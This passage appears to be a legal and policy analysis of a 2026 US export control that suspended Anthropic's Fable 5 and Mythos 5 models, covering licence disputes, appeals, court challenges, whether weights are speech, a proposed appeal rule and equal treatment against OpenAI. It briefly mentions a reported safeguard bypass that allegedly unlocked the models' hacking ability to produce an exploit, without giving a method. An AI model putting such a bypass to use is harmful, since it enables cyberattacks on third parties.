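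Neither a classification request nor a request for an advisory opinion would have helped Anthropic much. Lutnick relied on a provision that applies to any item subject to the EAR, so Fable 5 would have needed a licence whatever its classification. An advisory opinion could have addressed whether hosted access is an export, but BIS could have taken until mid-July to issue one.

Under ECCN 4E091, many disputes would have been about whether a closed model was ahead of the best published one. BIS let developers rely on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the Department of Energy, which know more about AI than licensing officers do. Suppose a developer had trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and believed that matching the best published model would take 3 × 10²⁶. If either agency had supported this figure in an opinion, the developer could have treated its weights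 as exempt without asking BIS. If the agency had instead estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶, the developer could still have filed a classification request with its own benchmark results, and BIS would have decided.

This arrangement was sensible, but a developer could rely only on opinions the two bodies had issued. BIS dropped the entry before either body had to settle a dispute.

### Disputes over a licence application

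A developer that needs a licence applies to BIS, which normally shares the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. If they disagree, the dispute goes to more senior officials in stages. Under BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications*, officials must resolve every application or refer it to the President within 90 days. The stages add up to exactly that:

| Stage | Who decides | Days allowed | Running total |
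|---|---|---|---|
| First check and referral | BIS | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Defense, State and Energy | 30 | 39 |
| First dispute stage | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Second dispute stage | Advisory Committee on Export Policy, by majority vote | 5 to escalate, 11 to decide | 69 |
| Third dispute stage | Export Administration Review Board, at cabinet level | 5 to escalate, 11 to decide | 85 |
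| Last stage | The President | 5 to escalate, no limit to decide | 90 |

The count can stop along the way, for example when the applicant agrees to a delay or officials are checking a foreign buyer.

Only the agencies can escalate a dispute. The applicant's main chance to take part is at the first stage, where it can present information in person at an open session, according to BIS's *Operating Committee (OC)*. A former chair of that committee wrote in an article for the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims that a company learns the decision but not the details behind it. If the Defense Department objects to a sale of weights to a bank in São Paulo, for example, the developer may never find out whether the problem was the bank's security, its staff or the model.

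When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must send the applicant its reasons, as far as national security allows. The applicant has 20 days to respond, and the refusal usually becomes final on the 45th day. If the agencies have used their full 90 days, a developer could wait about four and a half months for a final refusal that it can appeal.

The licensing procedure suits a shipment to a known buyer. A company could apply for a licence to give 100 named organisations access to a hosted model, but it can't list every member of the public who might sign up. The right to apply was therefore of little use for Fable 5, a consumer service.

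### Appeal to the Under Secretary

Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action can appeal to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. BIS's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, which contains the rules as of August 2026, excludes four kinds of action:

- the issue, amendment or revocation of a regulation;
- most penalties and denial orders, which have their own procedures;
- decisions on requests to change three lists of foreign parties, including the Entity List;
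- decisions on whether one licence exception covers certain military items.

Under the first exclusion, a developer could not have appealed the creation of ECCN 4E091, but it could apparently have appealed a decision that the entry covered its model. "Is informed" letters are not among the exclusions, so a developer should be able to appeal one, and so should any of its customers who lose access because of the letter.

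Lutnick's signature complicates an appeal because the right of appeal covers actions "taken by BIS", and the government could argue that a letter from the Commerce Secretary does not qualify. If it does qualify, the Under Secretary has to decide whether a superior was wrong, or delegate that decision to another BIS official. In July 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). An appeal would therefore have gone to an office whose head was already defending the letter.

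The appeal must include a full written argument and arrive within 45 days of the date on the written notice, which gave Anthropic a deadline of 27 July. The Under Secretary can grant or refuse an informal hearing, where the ordinary rules of evidence don't apply. The Under Secretary can also consider internal BIS documents that the developer has never seen. The final decision must be in writing and give reasons, but it is due only "within a reasonable time".

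A control stays in force during an appeal unless the Under Secretary agrees to suspend it. A developer whose product is offline therefore needs a quick decision, but officials lose nothing by waiting, so Anthropic would have been unwise to rely on an appeal.

### What a court can still decide

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including its sections on public comment and judicial review. The APA is the general statute on how federal agencies make and defend decisions. A company can usually use it to ask a court to set aside an agency decision that is arbitrary or was made without following the required procedure.

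ECRA removes what may have been Anthropic's best argument, that its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could produce the same exploit as Fable 5. Under the APA, a court could have asked whether the Commerce Department had considered that evidence and explained why it singled out the larger model. If the department ignores good evidence, ECRA gives the company no ordinary ground to sue.

Developers can still bring some claims in court. In 1992 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, said that a similar clause in an earlier export statute still let courts hear constitutional claims and claims that officials had exceeded the authority Congress gave them.

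Claims that an agency exceeded its authority are hard to win, because it isn't enough to show that a different reading of the law is better. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, brought one after BIS put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to block the listing because the company had not shown that BIS had violated a clear and mandatory command in the statute. The Supreme Court compared this kind of claim to a "Hail Mary pass" when it took a similarly strict view in a 2025 nuclear licensing case.

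Anthropic would still have had some basis for a challenge. The ECRA provision that Lutnick cited applies only to emerging or foundational technology, which the government must identify through an interagency process with notice and public comment. Kessler's statement that the letter had no interagency review is useful evidence for a challenger. The government could answer that the review requirement applies to the technology, not to each letter, but it would then have to show when it had identified models like Fable 5 as emerging or foundational.

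Winning on that point might not be enough, because Lutnick also cited the EAR provision on military intelligence. But a worldwide requirement is hard to fit within that provision too.

A due process claim challenges how officials reached a decision, not whether they were right. The leading precedent is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (D.C. Circuit, 2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese citizens, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a naval training area. CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investment, objected on security grounds, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. The statute barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review the procedure. It ruled that before taking Ralls's property, the government had to give the company notice, access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it.

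The Anthropic letter would do badly on that test, since it gave no technical details. But Anthropic would first have to show that the government had taken something the Constitution protects. Ralls had to sell companies it already owned, while Anthropic kept its models and lost permission to offer them to foreigners. Courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to foreign trade. Anthropic could reply that the order also shut down its American business in practice. A court might accept this, although the government could say that the business shut down because the company couldn't check nationality.

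A developer that succeeded would get a fairer procedure but would not necessarily get its model back. The government could disclose the evidence, hear the developer's answer and impose the same control again. If the evidence is classified, BIS's rules let the agency show it only to the judge, so the developer's lawyers may have to argue against evidence they can't read.

The Constitution also prohibits officials from punishing a company for its opinions. Anthropic tested this in a separate case, filed in March, after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in August, finding that officials had wanted to make a public example of it for criticising the government.

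Anthropic then lost a narrower case over the same dispute, so two courts reached opposite results about the same company's conduct. A divided D.C. Circuit panel accepted the Pentagon's national security reasons, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Neither case was about export controls, but a challenge to a Commerce Department order could easily end up in the D.C. Circuit.

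### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known lawsuit against the June order came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, built its platform on Anthropic's models. Its developers include Canadians working in Canada, so the order would have affected Legion even if Anthropic had been able to keep serving Americans. Legion sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, asked the judge to cancel the order, and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

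MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which gave it a possible property interest for a due process claim. Legion also argued that the order exceeded both ECRA and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. According to Harvard Law Review, it called the model's answers "informational materials", which the emergency powers act protects. Lutnick had not cited that act, so this argument would have mattered mainly if the government had later relied on it.

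Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because it could not regain ground lost to competitors during a suspension. A company must show irreparable harm to get an early injunction, and Legion's claim was plausible, although Anthropic's other models had stayed online. Customers in this position otherwise have little protection. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that a government can order the withdrawal of a commercially hosted model at any time, without notice.

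The court never ruled on any of this. The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement a week after Legion sued, and Legion dropped the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm, confirms that the dismissal followed the return of international access. Even if Legion had requested an injunction on the day it sued, the court's rules would have given the government seven days, until 30 June, to respond.

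Legion might have been able to continue its case. Courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to decide, but they make an exception when an official action ends too soon for a court to review it and is likely to happen again to the same party. They are also wary of dismissing a case when the government ends a policy after someone sues. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), officials had removed a man from the No Fly List and said they would not put him back on it based on the information they had at the time. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because the officials had not shown that they wouldn't do the same thing again.

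Lutnick had reserved the right to change Anthropic's licence requirements, which would have helped Legion make this argument. But Legion had its model back, and a longer case would mostly have benefited others. Anthropic had the largest stake, but it depended on the goodwill of the same officials for its next release and did not join the suit. When reporters asked about the case, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its partnership. Short-lived controls are therefore likely to go unreviewed, even where the law allows review.

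### Whether weights are speech

If model weights are speech, the First Amendment limits the government's power to require permission to share them. No federal appeals court appears to have decided whether they are speech. The closest precedents are two cases from around 2000 about encryption software.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him by two votes to one. It found that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, and that the export rules gave officials too much discretion to suppress it. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case with more judges, but the government relaxed its encryption rules before that could happen. The withdrawn ruling is not binding precedent.

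Junger's case reached the Sixth Circuit, the appeals court for Ohio and neighbouring states, in 2000. That court also held that the First Amendment protects source code. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It added that the government may regulate what code does if it has a substantial reason. The court then sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

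People who think weights are speech can build on both cases. Researchers exchange weights, study them to learn how models work, and publish what they find. When a laboratory posts its weights, others can check its claims in ways that a written summary doesn't allow. Supporters can also argue that a paper printing the two weights of the toy model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ would clearly be speech, and that a file of a trillion weights contains the same kind of information. In 2001 another appeals court, the Second Circuit, rejected the idea that a program loses protection because it needs a computer to run.

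On the other side, the panel in Bernstein relied on the fact that programmers read and write source code, whereas nobody reads a trillion weights. The panel expressly left open the status of object code, which weights resemble more closely. An optimisation algorithm also sets the individual numbers, rather than a person. The developer chooses the data and training methods, but a reader couldn't recover those choices from the file. People mostly want the weights to run the model.

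The case against protecting weights looks stronger for a private copy sold to a bank, where the parties are trading a working product, than for weights that a researcher posts for others to study. Courts may well give weights some protection, depending on what the developer is doing with them.

Under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the government would then have to show that a control serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and restricts no more speech than necessary. A licence requirement for closed weights could probably pass this test. Requiring permission before the first upload of open weights would be much harder to defend because it stops publication in advance, but a control on open weights can only work before that upload.

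A control on hosted access raises the separate questions of whether a model's answers are speech and whether users have a right to receive them. In 2025, at an early stage of a case over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A user's own questions and a document that a person writes with a model's help are easier to protect.

The encryption cases also matter for how appeals should work. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that a censor must act within a short, fixed time, get a prompt decision from a court, and bear the burden of proof. The panel in *Bernstein* found that the export rules failed this standard because they set no time limit once a dispute reached the President and allowed the appeals official to take a "reasonable time", the same phrase BIS uses today. Firm deadlines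 for appeals would therefore help the government defend a control if a court treated weights as speech.

### The parts of an appeal rule

Several proposals since June would give Congress a larger role. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (Maldonado, 2026) calls on Congress to settle the government's power to shut down a model. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a new AI security review agency created by statute. Senators have also asked for the public process and standards behind such restrictions in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026).

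A usable appeal rule has to turn these aims into dates and duties. One version, counting from the day the developer receives the letter, would look like this:

| Part | Current rules and the June letter | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Private letter to the company | Letter at once; public notice within two days |
| Reasons | No technical details in the letter | Written reasons within two days, including what would end the control |
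| Evidence | Whatever the department makes available | All unclassified evidence within three days, with a summary of the rest |
| Reviewer | The head of BIS | Outside technical experts with security clearances |
| Deadline | "Reasonable time" | Experts report by day 10; an official outside BIS decides by day 14 |
| Effect during appeal | Control stays unless the Under Secretary suspends it | Control stays, except for vetted staff and government testers |
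| Burden of proof | Developer explains why BIS should reverse the action | Government proves that the control is needed |
| Expiry | "Until further notice" | Ends on day 14 without a decision, and on day 60 at the latest |

**Notice and reasons.** Letters often concern a particular Chinese chip buyer, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Secrecy makes sense in those cases because publicity might alert the buyer. That reason doesn't apply when a letter takes a consumer product offline. Even members of Congress had to rely on "publicly available accounts" six days later, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo. A public notice could leave out the details of a flaw until the developer has fixed it.

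Just Security suggests that the department explain the threat, the steps that would resolve it, and whether other models might face similar restrictions. The steps would be the most useful to the developer. Officials worried about both a jailbreak and Chinese access would have to name both concerns, or disclose the one about Chinese access only to the cleared experts.

**Evidence and reviewers.** *Ralls* supports disclosing unclassified evidence. The reviewers would also see the classified evidence, so at least one party outside the department could check it. CAISI, which Steptoe describes as the Commerce Department's own AI lab, did the testing in June. Its staff worked for the department that had issued the order, though they may have been entirely fair. Reviewers could instead come from the federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists proposed for testing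 models.

The experts would need a narrow question. They could run the reported prompts on the suspended model and on models that anyone can already use, with the same number of attempts and the same computing power for each. If Fable 5 produced a working exploit in 30 of 100 attempts and an older model did so in 28, the bypass would have added little. If the older model succeeded only twice, Anthropic's defence would be much weaker. Tests like these can take days, whereas a full assessment of a model's capabilities takes much longer.

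BIS can ban a suspected violator from exporting for up to 180 days without a hearing, but it already decides appeals against these bans quickly. An administrative law judge has ten working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary then has five more to make it. If Anthropic had been able to file such an appeal on Monday 15 June, the final decision could have come as late as 8 July, allowing for two federal holidays. That would have been a week after Fable 5 was back. Appeals over hosted models need a shorter deadline because users can switch to a competitor within minutes.

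**Effect during the appeal.** Developers would prefer an appeal to suspend the control automatically. The case against this can be put as a comparison of expected costs. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the daily harm from leaving a dangerous model online, and L the daily loss from suspending a harmless one. Keeping the control costs less when

p × H > (1 − p) × L, or p > L ÷ (H + L).

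If H is 50 times L, the control is worth keeping as long as p is above about 2 per cent. Officials can easily meet that standard on the first night, when they have a credible report but no tests. But the losses tend to grow as customers rebuild their products on other models. If L rises tenfold, p must be above about 17 per cent, and by then officials should have test results.

Vetted employees and government testers are a separate case because they pose less risk and can help find the problem. In June, the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been evaluating the models, lost access along with Anthropic's foreign staff. Exempting both groups would have reduced security very little.

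**Burden of proof.** By day 14, the government should have to show that the model more likely than not gives users meaningful help beyond what other available tools provide, and that narrower measures, such as blocking certain requests, are inadequate. These are findings about the model and its safeguards, so officials wouldn't have to wait for an attack. The first requirement is still demanding when the possible harm is extreme. If H were 10,000 times L, even a one per cent chance of danger would justify keeping the control, so Congress might reasonably set a lower standard for biological weapons than for hacking.

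**Expiry.** The control would lapse if officials missed the day-14 deadline, which makes the deadline binding. A control that survived review would end on day 60 unless the department published a listing that covered every model matching a technical description. The department could not send a new letter on the same evidence. Sixty days is a short time to write a good listing, but BIS could start with a narrow one under the temporary 0Y521 category.

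BIS could adopt most of these parts by regulation, but a later Secretary could repeal them just as easily, without public comment. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* favors legislation because it would bind the next administration too. Legislation would also be needed for a court to review the final decision on the evidence, since ECRA now rules out such review.

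### The 18 days under such a rule

With 12 June as day 0, the rule and the actual events compare as follows:

| Day | What happened in 2026 | What the rule would have required |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Friday 12 June) | Lutnick's letter arrives and both models go offline | The same |
| 2 (14 June) | Both models remain offline | Commerce gives written reasons and publishes a notice |
| 3 (15 June) | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials | Anthropic gets the unclassified evidence; vetted staff and government testers regain access |
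| 5 (17 June) | Talks continue | Anthropic files its answer |
| 10 (22 June) | Talks continue | The experts report |
| 14 (26 June) | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | An official outside BIS decides, or the control lapses |
| 18 (30 June) | Commerce withdraws the requirement | Control remains only if the official upheld it |
| 60 (11 August) | Both models are available, with Mythos 5 limited to partners | Latest possible end of the control |

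If the experts had confirmed that Haiku 4.5 could do the same thing, Fable 5 could have returned on 26 June, four days before the control was actually withdrawn. If they had found a serious flaw, the control might have lasted until Anthropic had a better classifier, which may still have been 30 June. So for the public, the rule would have changed the length of the suspension by only a few days.

Anthropic's foreign staff would have gained more. They got permission to use Mythos 5 on day 14 and Fable 5 on day 18, but would have had both by day 3. Some could presumably have worked on the new classifier.

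The rule would also have produced a written finding on whether the bypass was dangerous, which is still in dispute. Other developers could have compared their own models with that finding, and Legion would have had a reasoned decision to challenge.

The deadlines carry some risk. An expert team could miss a real danger in ten days, and unsure officials could let a dangerous model back online. Officials could reduce that risk by asking for a partial return, as Lutnick did with Mythos 5, or by issuing a new letter if they found new evidence. A developer might also stall for two weeks by withholding access to its model, so days when the experts can't run their tests shouldn't count toward the deadline.

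Officials can avoid an appeal rule by asking a company to act voluntarily instead of sending a letter. They first gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take its models down voluntarily. If the company had agreed, there would have been no order to appeal. OpenAI did limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request. Congress could require officials to confirm any such request in writing within a day and to treat it as a control that can be appealed. Some companies would still comply quietly, because they expect to need the same officials' cooperation on their next model.

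## Equal treatment of developers

An appeal can establish whether a control on one model was justified, but not whether officials should also have controlled a rival's model. Equal treatment means that models which raise the same concern for the government face the same requirement, whoever made them. If the concern is hacking ability, officials should require a licence for both of two equally capable models or for neither.

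The principle of equal treatment comes from the rule of law. Frazier (2026), writing in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* the day after the June letter, calls it "generality" and argues that if the administration thought it lawful and necessary to restrict Anthropic's models, it should have been preparing letters to other laboratories. Officials can satisfy generality by restricting both models or neither, so the principle doesn't favour leniency.

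### What makes two models alike

*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two theories of control. Officials following a capability-based approach control any model with a sensitive ability, while those following an incremental-risk approach ask what the model adds to what an adversary can already get elsewhere. Hoefer expects the capability-based approach to cover far more models, since nearly every frontier model can do something officials could call sensitive. It is also easier to run, because judging what a model adds requires knowing what models all over the world can do.

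The incremental approach fails when two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week. Each can truthfully argue that its model adds no danger beyond the other's, so officials would control neither. The FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill with three tiers of developer, seems to avoid this. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer could cite a textbook in its defence, but not a rival's chatbot, so officials would treat both models the same way. However, they could also restrict a model when a dozen others offer the same help, which would achieve little.

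### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's test. Over 100 experts also wrote in an open letter that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at finding vulnerabilities, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*. But the White House had no plan to extend the controls to other companies, Digital Today reported, citing The Information.

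Anthropic's comparison doesn't prove that officials treated like models differently, because the two sides were comparing different things. Anthropic compared the results of one bypass with what other models do without one. Officials believed that the bypass opened up the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, and if it did, the right comparison is between models with their safeguards off. Anthropic made a weaker claim about that comparison, saying that GPT-5.5 was level on only part of the Mythos cybersecurity benchmark. Its complaint is therefore strong if the bypass was narrow, but much weaker if the bypass opened up the model's full hacking ability.

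Four members of the House asked for the missing evidence on 18 June. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether the ability was unique to one developer, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and whether other developers would get letters.

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, made the request that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 eight days later, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

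GPT-5.6 was close to Anthropic's models in hacking ability but perhaps not equal to them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reported that the strongest version was competitive with Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, on the ExploitBench test and used about a third as many output tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete one by itself. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) judged that it lagged slightly behind Mythos 5.

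| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When officials intervened | Three days after release | Before release |
| How | Licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | Request |
| Who had access at first | No customers | About 20 companies |
| Time until officials cleared a general release | 18 days for Fable 5 | 12 days |
| Order that the company could challenge | Yes | No |

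The end date for OpenAI is 8 July, when the administration gave it the go-ahead, according to the Center for American Progress.

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was "no longer being singled out". That describes the outcome fairly, since officials restricted both companies' newest models to customers they had approved. But GPT-5.5, the model Anthropic had named, stayed on sale throughout. The difference in methods also hurt Anthropic more, because it had to withdraw products that customers were already using, whereas OpenAI's customers only had to wait for a new one.

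OpenAI's disadvantage was that it had no order to appeal. It called the arrangement voluntary but said this kind of process should not become the "long-term default".

### The government's reason

Officials mostly attributed the difference to Anthropic's conduct. A senior official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding to the warning had led to the controls and damaged the government's trust in it. On this account, officials prefer to ask, and they send a letter only when a company refuses. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for a month and agreed to the limits, so it got no letter.

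Conduct can justify treating two companies differently. A developer that fixes flaws within hours poses less risk than one that argues for a week, even if their models are identical. Regulators in other fields often ask for a voluntary recall before ordering one. But the comparison is fair only if officials make the same request of every company with the same problem. There is no public evidence that they asked OpenAI to do anything about GPT-5.5, and Anthropic denies that it refused to fix anything.

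Some officials gave reasons unrelated to the developer's conduct. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). That reason would apply equally to any model with the same abilities, however helpful its developer. In July, Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that the letter was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global, he also said that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the June executive order. That path is supposed to be voluntary, but if declining it makes a letter more likely, BIS is judging developers on their willingness to cooperate as well as on the danger of their models.

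Kessler also called the restrictions a step toward objective standards for the whole government (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Both could be right, since a first case often comes before a general rule, but it matters whether that rule follows.

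### Other lines a rule can draw

A published rule can also treat similar models differently, as ECCN 4E091 did when it exempted open weights. The exemption is easy to justify only for weights that are already public. It burdens companies that sell access to closed models and compete with free downloads. In August, five senators warned in a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand that unpredictable restrictions were pushing customers toward Chinese open models. They noted that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on the Entity List had roughly doubled after Anthropic's suspension. The rise suggests that investors expected the laboratory to benefit, but it is weak evidence of what customers did.

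A developer's size is easier to defend as a basis for paperwork requirements than for restrictions. In a statement from Representative Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Franklin argued that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". His argument supports sparing small firms the cost of audits, but not exempting their dangerous models from an emergency order.

The FRONTIER Act largely respects this distinction. Its heavier duties depend on size, but its emergency orders can apply to any developer above the compute threshold. The AI Kill Switch Act, a separate House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow advanced models. It covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year, according to Representative Lieu's office (2026). If two firms had identical models but one earned $499 million a year and the other $500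 million, officials could use this power only against the second.

The 2025 rule also distinguished companies by where they were headquartered. Headquarters are relevant to who should receive weights, because a government can put pressure on companies based in its territory and a parent company can tell a subsidiary to hand over files. They are less useful for deciding what a developer may do with its own model. The rule burdened well-run companies in friendly countries that BIS had left off its list, such as the Indian developer with a data centre in Germany. A fairer rule would use headquarters as an initial presumption and let a company overcome it by passing the same security audit and a check on its owners.

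A rule that treats every foreign employee as a risk also burdens some developers much more than others. If two laboratories each have 500 engineers, and 300 are foreign nationals at one and 50 at the other, the rule excludes 60 per cent of the first team and 10 per cent of the second. Foreign governments may still be able to pressure their citizens abroad, which is a reason to check who can copy the weights. According to ChinaTalk, the Biden administration generally exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from the deemed-export rule because of concerns about the effect on business.

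The June letter also cut off access for foreign employees at other US companies and for cyber defenders from partner countries, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. Individual vetting would be fairer and probably safer, because it would also catch an American employee who planned to steal the weights.

### Why the Constitution gives little help

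The constitutional guarantee of equal protection applies to the federal government through the Fifth Amendment, but companies can rarely use it. Courts closely scrutinize rules that classify people by race or sex, but they ask only whether ordinary economic rules are rationally related to a legitimate aim. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that a court will accept any conceivable justification, even if it was not the government's actual reason.

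A company outside any protected group can still sue as a "class of one". In the leading case, *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land for access before it would connect her to the public water supply, although it had asked other owners for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her suit go ahead because she alleged that the village had intentionally treated her differently from others in the same position, with no rational basis.

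Anthropic would have had a much harder case than Olech. Olech could compare 33 feet with 15, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 did not have the same score on any published measure. The government could also offer several rational grounds for the difference in treatment, including the bypass, Anthropic's response and the suspected Chinese access to Mythos. It might not have to prove that any of them was the real reason.

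The Supreme Court narrowed these claims in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), when it refused to let public employees bring them. It reasoned that some decisions necessarily depend on individual judgement, such as a police officer's decision to stop one speeding driver among many. The government could argue that issuing an "is informed" letter is also such a decision. Even a win might not help the company much, because officials could restore equality by restricting its competitor too.

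Mark and Scher think a court is highly unlikely to overturn the refusal or termination of an AI licence on equal protection grounds. They still advise regulators to apply clear standards and document each failure to comply, in case one developer gets more refusals than others. A company may have more success using unequal treatment as evidence that the government retaliated against it for its opinions, which is a First Amendment claim. The digital rights group EFF made that argument about the Pentagon's earlier sanctions on Anthropic.

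If courts offer so little protection, the export rules themselves have to provide it.

### Rules that require equal treatment

The most direct solution is a published class rule that specifies a hazard, a test and a score, and requires a licence for every model that reaches that score. Hoefer points out that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already evaluates frontier models before release. The government has no published standard linking test results to restrictions. The senators asked for criteria that distinguish between isolated jailbreaks, flaws that a developer can fix, and abilities that pose an unacceptable risk. They also asked for the criteria to be applied consistently to developers with comparable models.

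Until such a rule exists, officials could be required to test comparable models after each letter. They might have three days to list models that score similarly on a quick screening test, and until day 21 to run the full test on all of them. By day 30, they would have to either impose the same requirement on every model that matched the one named in the letter or lift it from that model.

Officials would also need a rule for small differences in scores. Suppose the suspended model succeeds in 30 of 100 attempts and a rival in 24. The standard error of the difference is

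√(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 percentage points, the same as the gap itself. The models could easily be equally able. To tell a real gap of 6 points from chance with the usual 95 per cent confidence, the testers would need about 420 attempts on each model. If officials could act on any difference in score, they could nearly always find one that justified restricting a company they disliked.

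A letter should also become a general rule or expire, as it would under the 60-day limit proposed above for an appeal rule. The FRONTIER Act limits how long orders last but doesn't require them to become general rules. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, a provisional emergency order expires after 45 days and a final order after 90, and the Commerce Secretary can renew a final order only on a new finding. If a final order follows a provisional one, officials could restrict a single company's model for 135 days without examining any other company's. Congress could fix this by requiring test results for comparable models before each renewal.

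The bill is better at making officials give reasons. Each order must state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for ending it, and Congress receives a copy. A public version would let rival developers check whether the same reasons apply to their own models. The bill also makes these orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could not choose a harsher measure for a company they disliked. However, they might avoid this limit by citing another ground, such as the risk of military-intelligence use that Lutnick cited in June.

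As a further safeguard, the bill requires the largest developers to hire licensed outside organisations as assessors. These assessors must disclose their funding, show that they are independent of the AI industry, and tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk. But each assessor proposes its own benchmarks when it applies for a licence, so two developers with identical models could get different verdicts if they hired different assessors. The government would set minimum requirements, which would reduce this problem but not remove it. When the purpose is to compare models, one team should test them all, and the people who score the answers should not know which company's model produced them.

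Favouritism can also affect who gets early access. The Center for American Progress describes hypothetical cases in which officials secretly approve one political party as a "trusted partner" before an election and refuse the other, or clear the model of a company in which the President's family has invested. No such case is known, but outsiders could not easily detect one. Amodei, writing before the letter, called for safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" and proposed limiting the power to block models to four named risks. The government could reduce the risk of favouritism by publishing its criteria for partners, recording refusals and barring officials from deciding cases in which they have a financial interest.

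These rules would also have to cover requests like the one to OpenAI. The senators asked what legal authority officials rely on when they tell a company to change a model and mention a possible export control, even informally. They also asked how officials record such demands.

### Acting on one urgent danger

The main objection is that officials may learn of a serious danger in one model and have no time to examine the rest. Hoefer takes this seriously because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for a complete comparison may act too late.

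The rules above would still allow a letter on the first night, but they would require officials to make the comparison afterwards. A company might therefore face unequal treatment for up to 30 days, but not indefinitely. The comparison also matters for security. Officials need to know quickly if three other models give attackers the same help, because suspending one would then mostly send the attackers to the other three.

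A stronger version of the objection is that officials might hesitate to restrict one dangerous model if they then had to restrict four. Suspending every leading model at once could disrupt hospitals, banks and the security teams that use them. This drawback is real, but officials could reduce it by choosing a milder measure they are willing to apply to all four, such as blocking a type of request or limiting access to verified customers. If officials would accept the danger from three models because those models are too useful to suspend, it is hard to see why they shouldn't accept it from the fourth.

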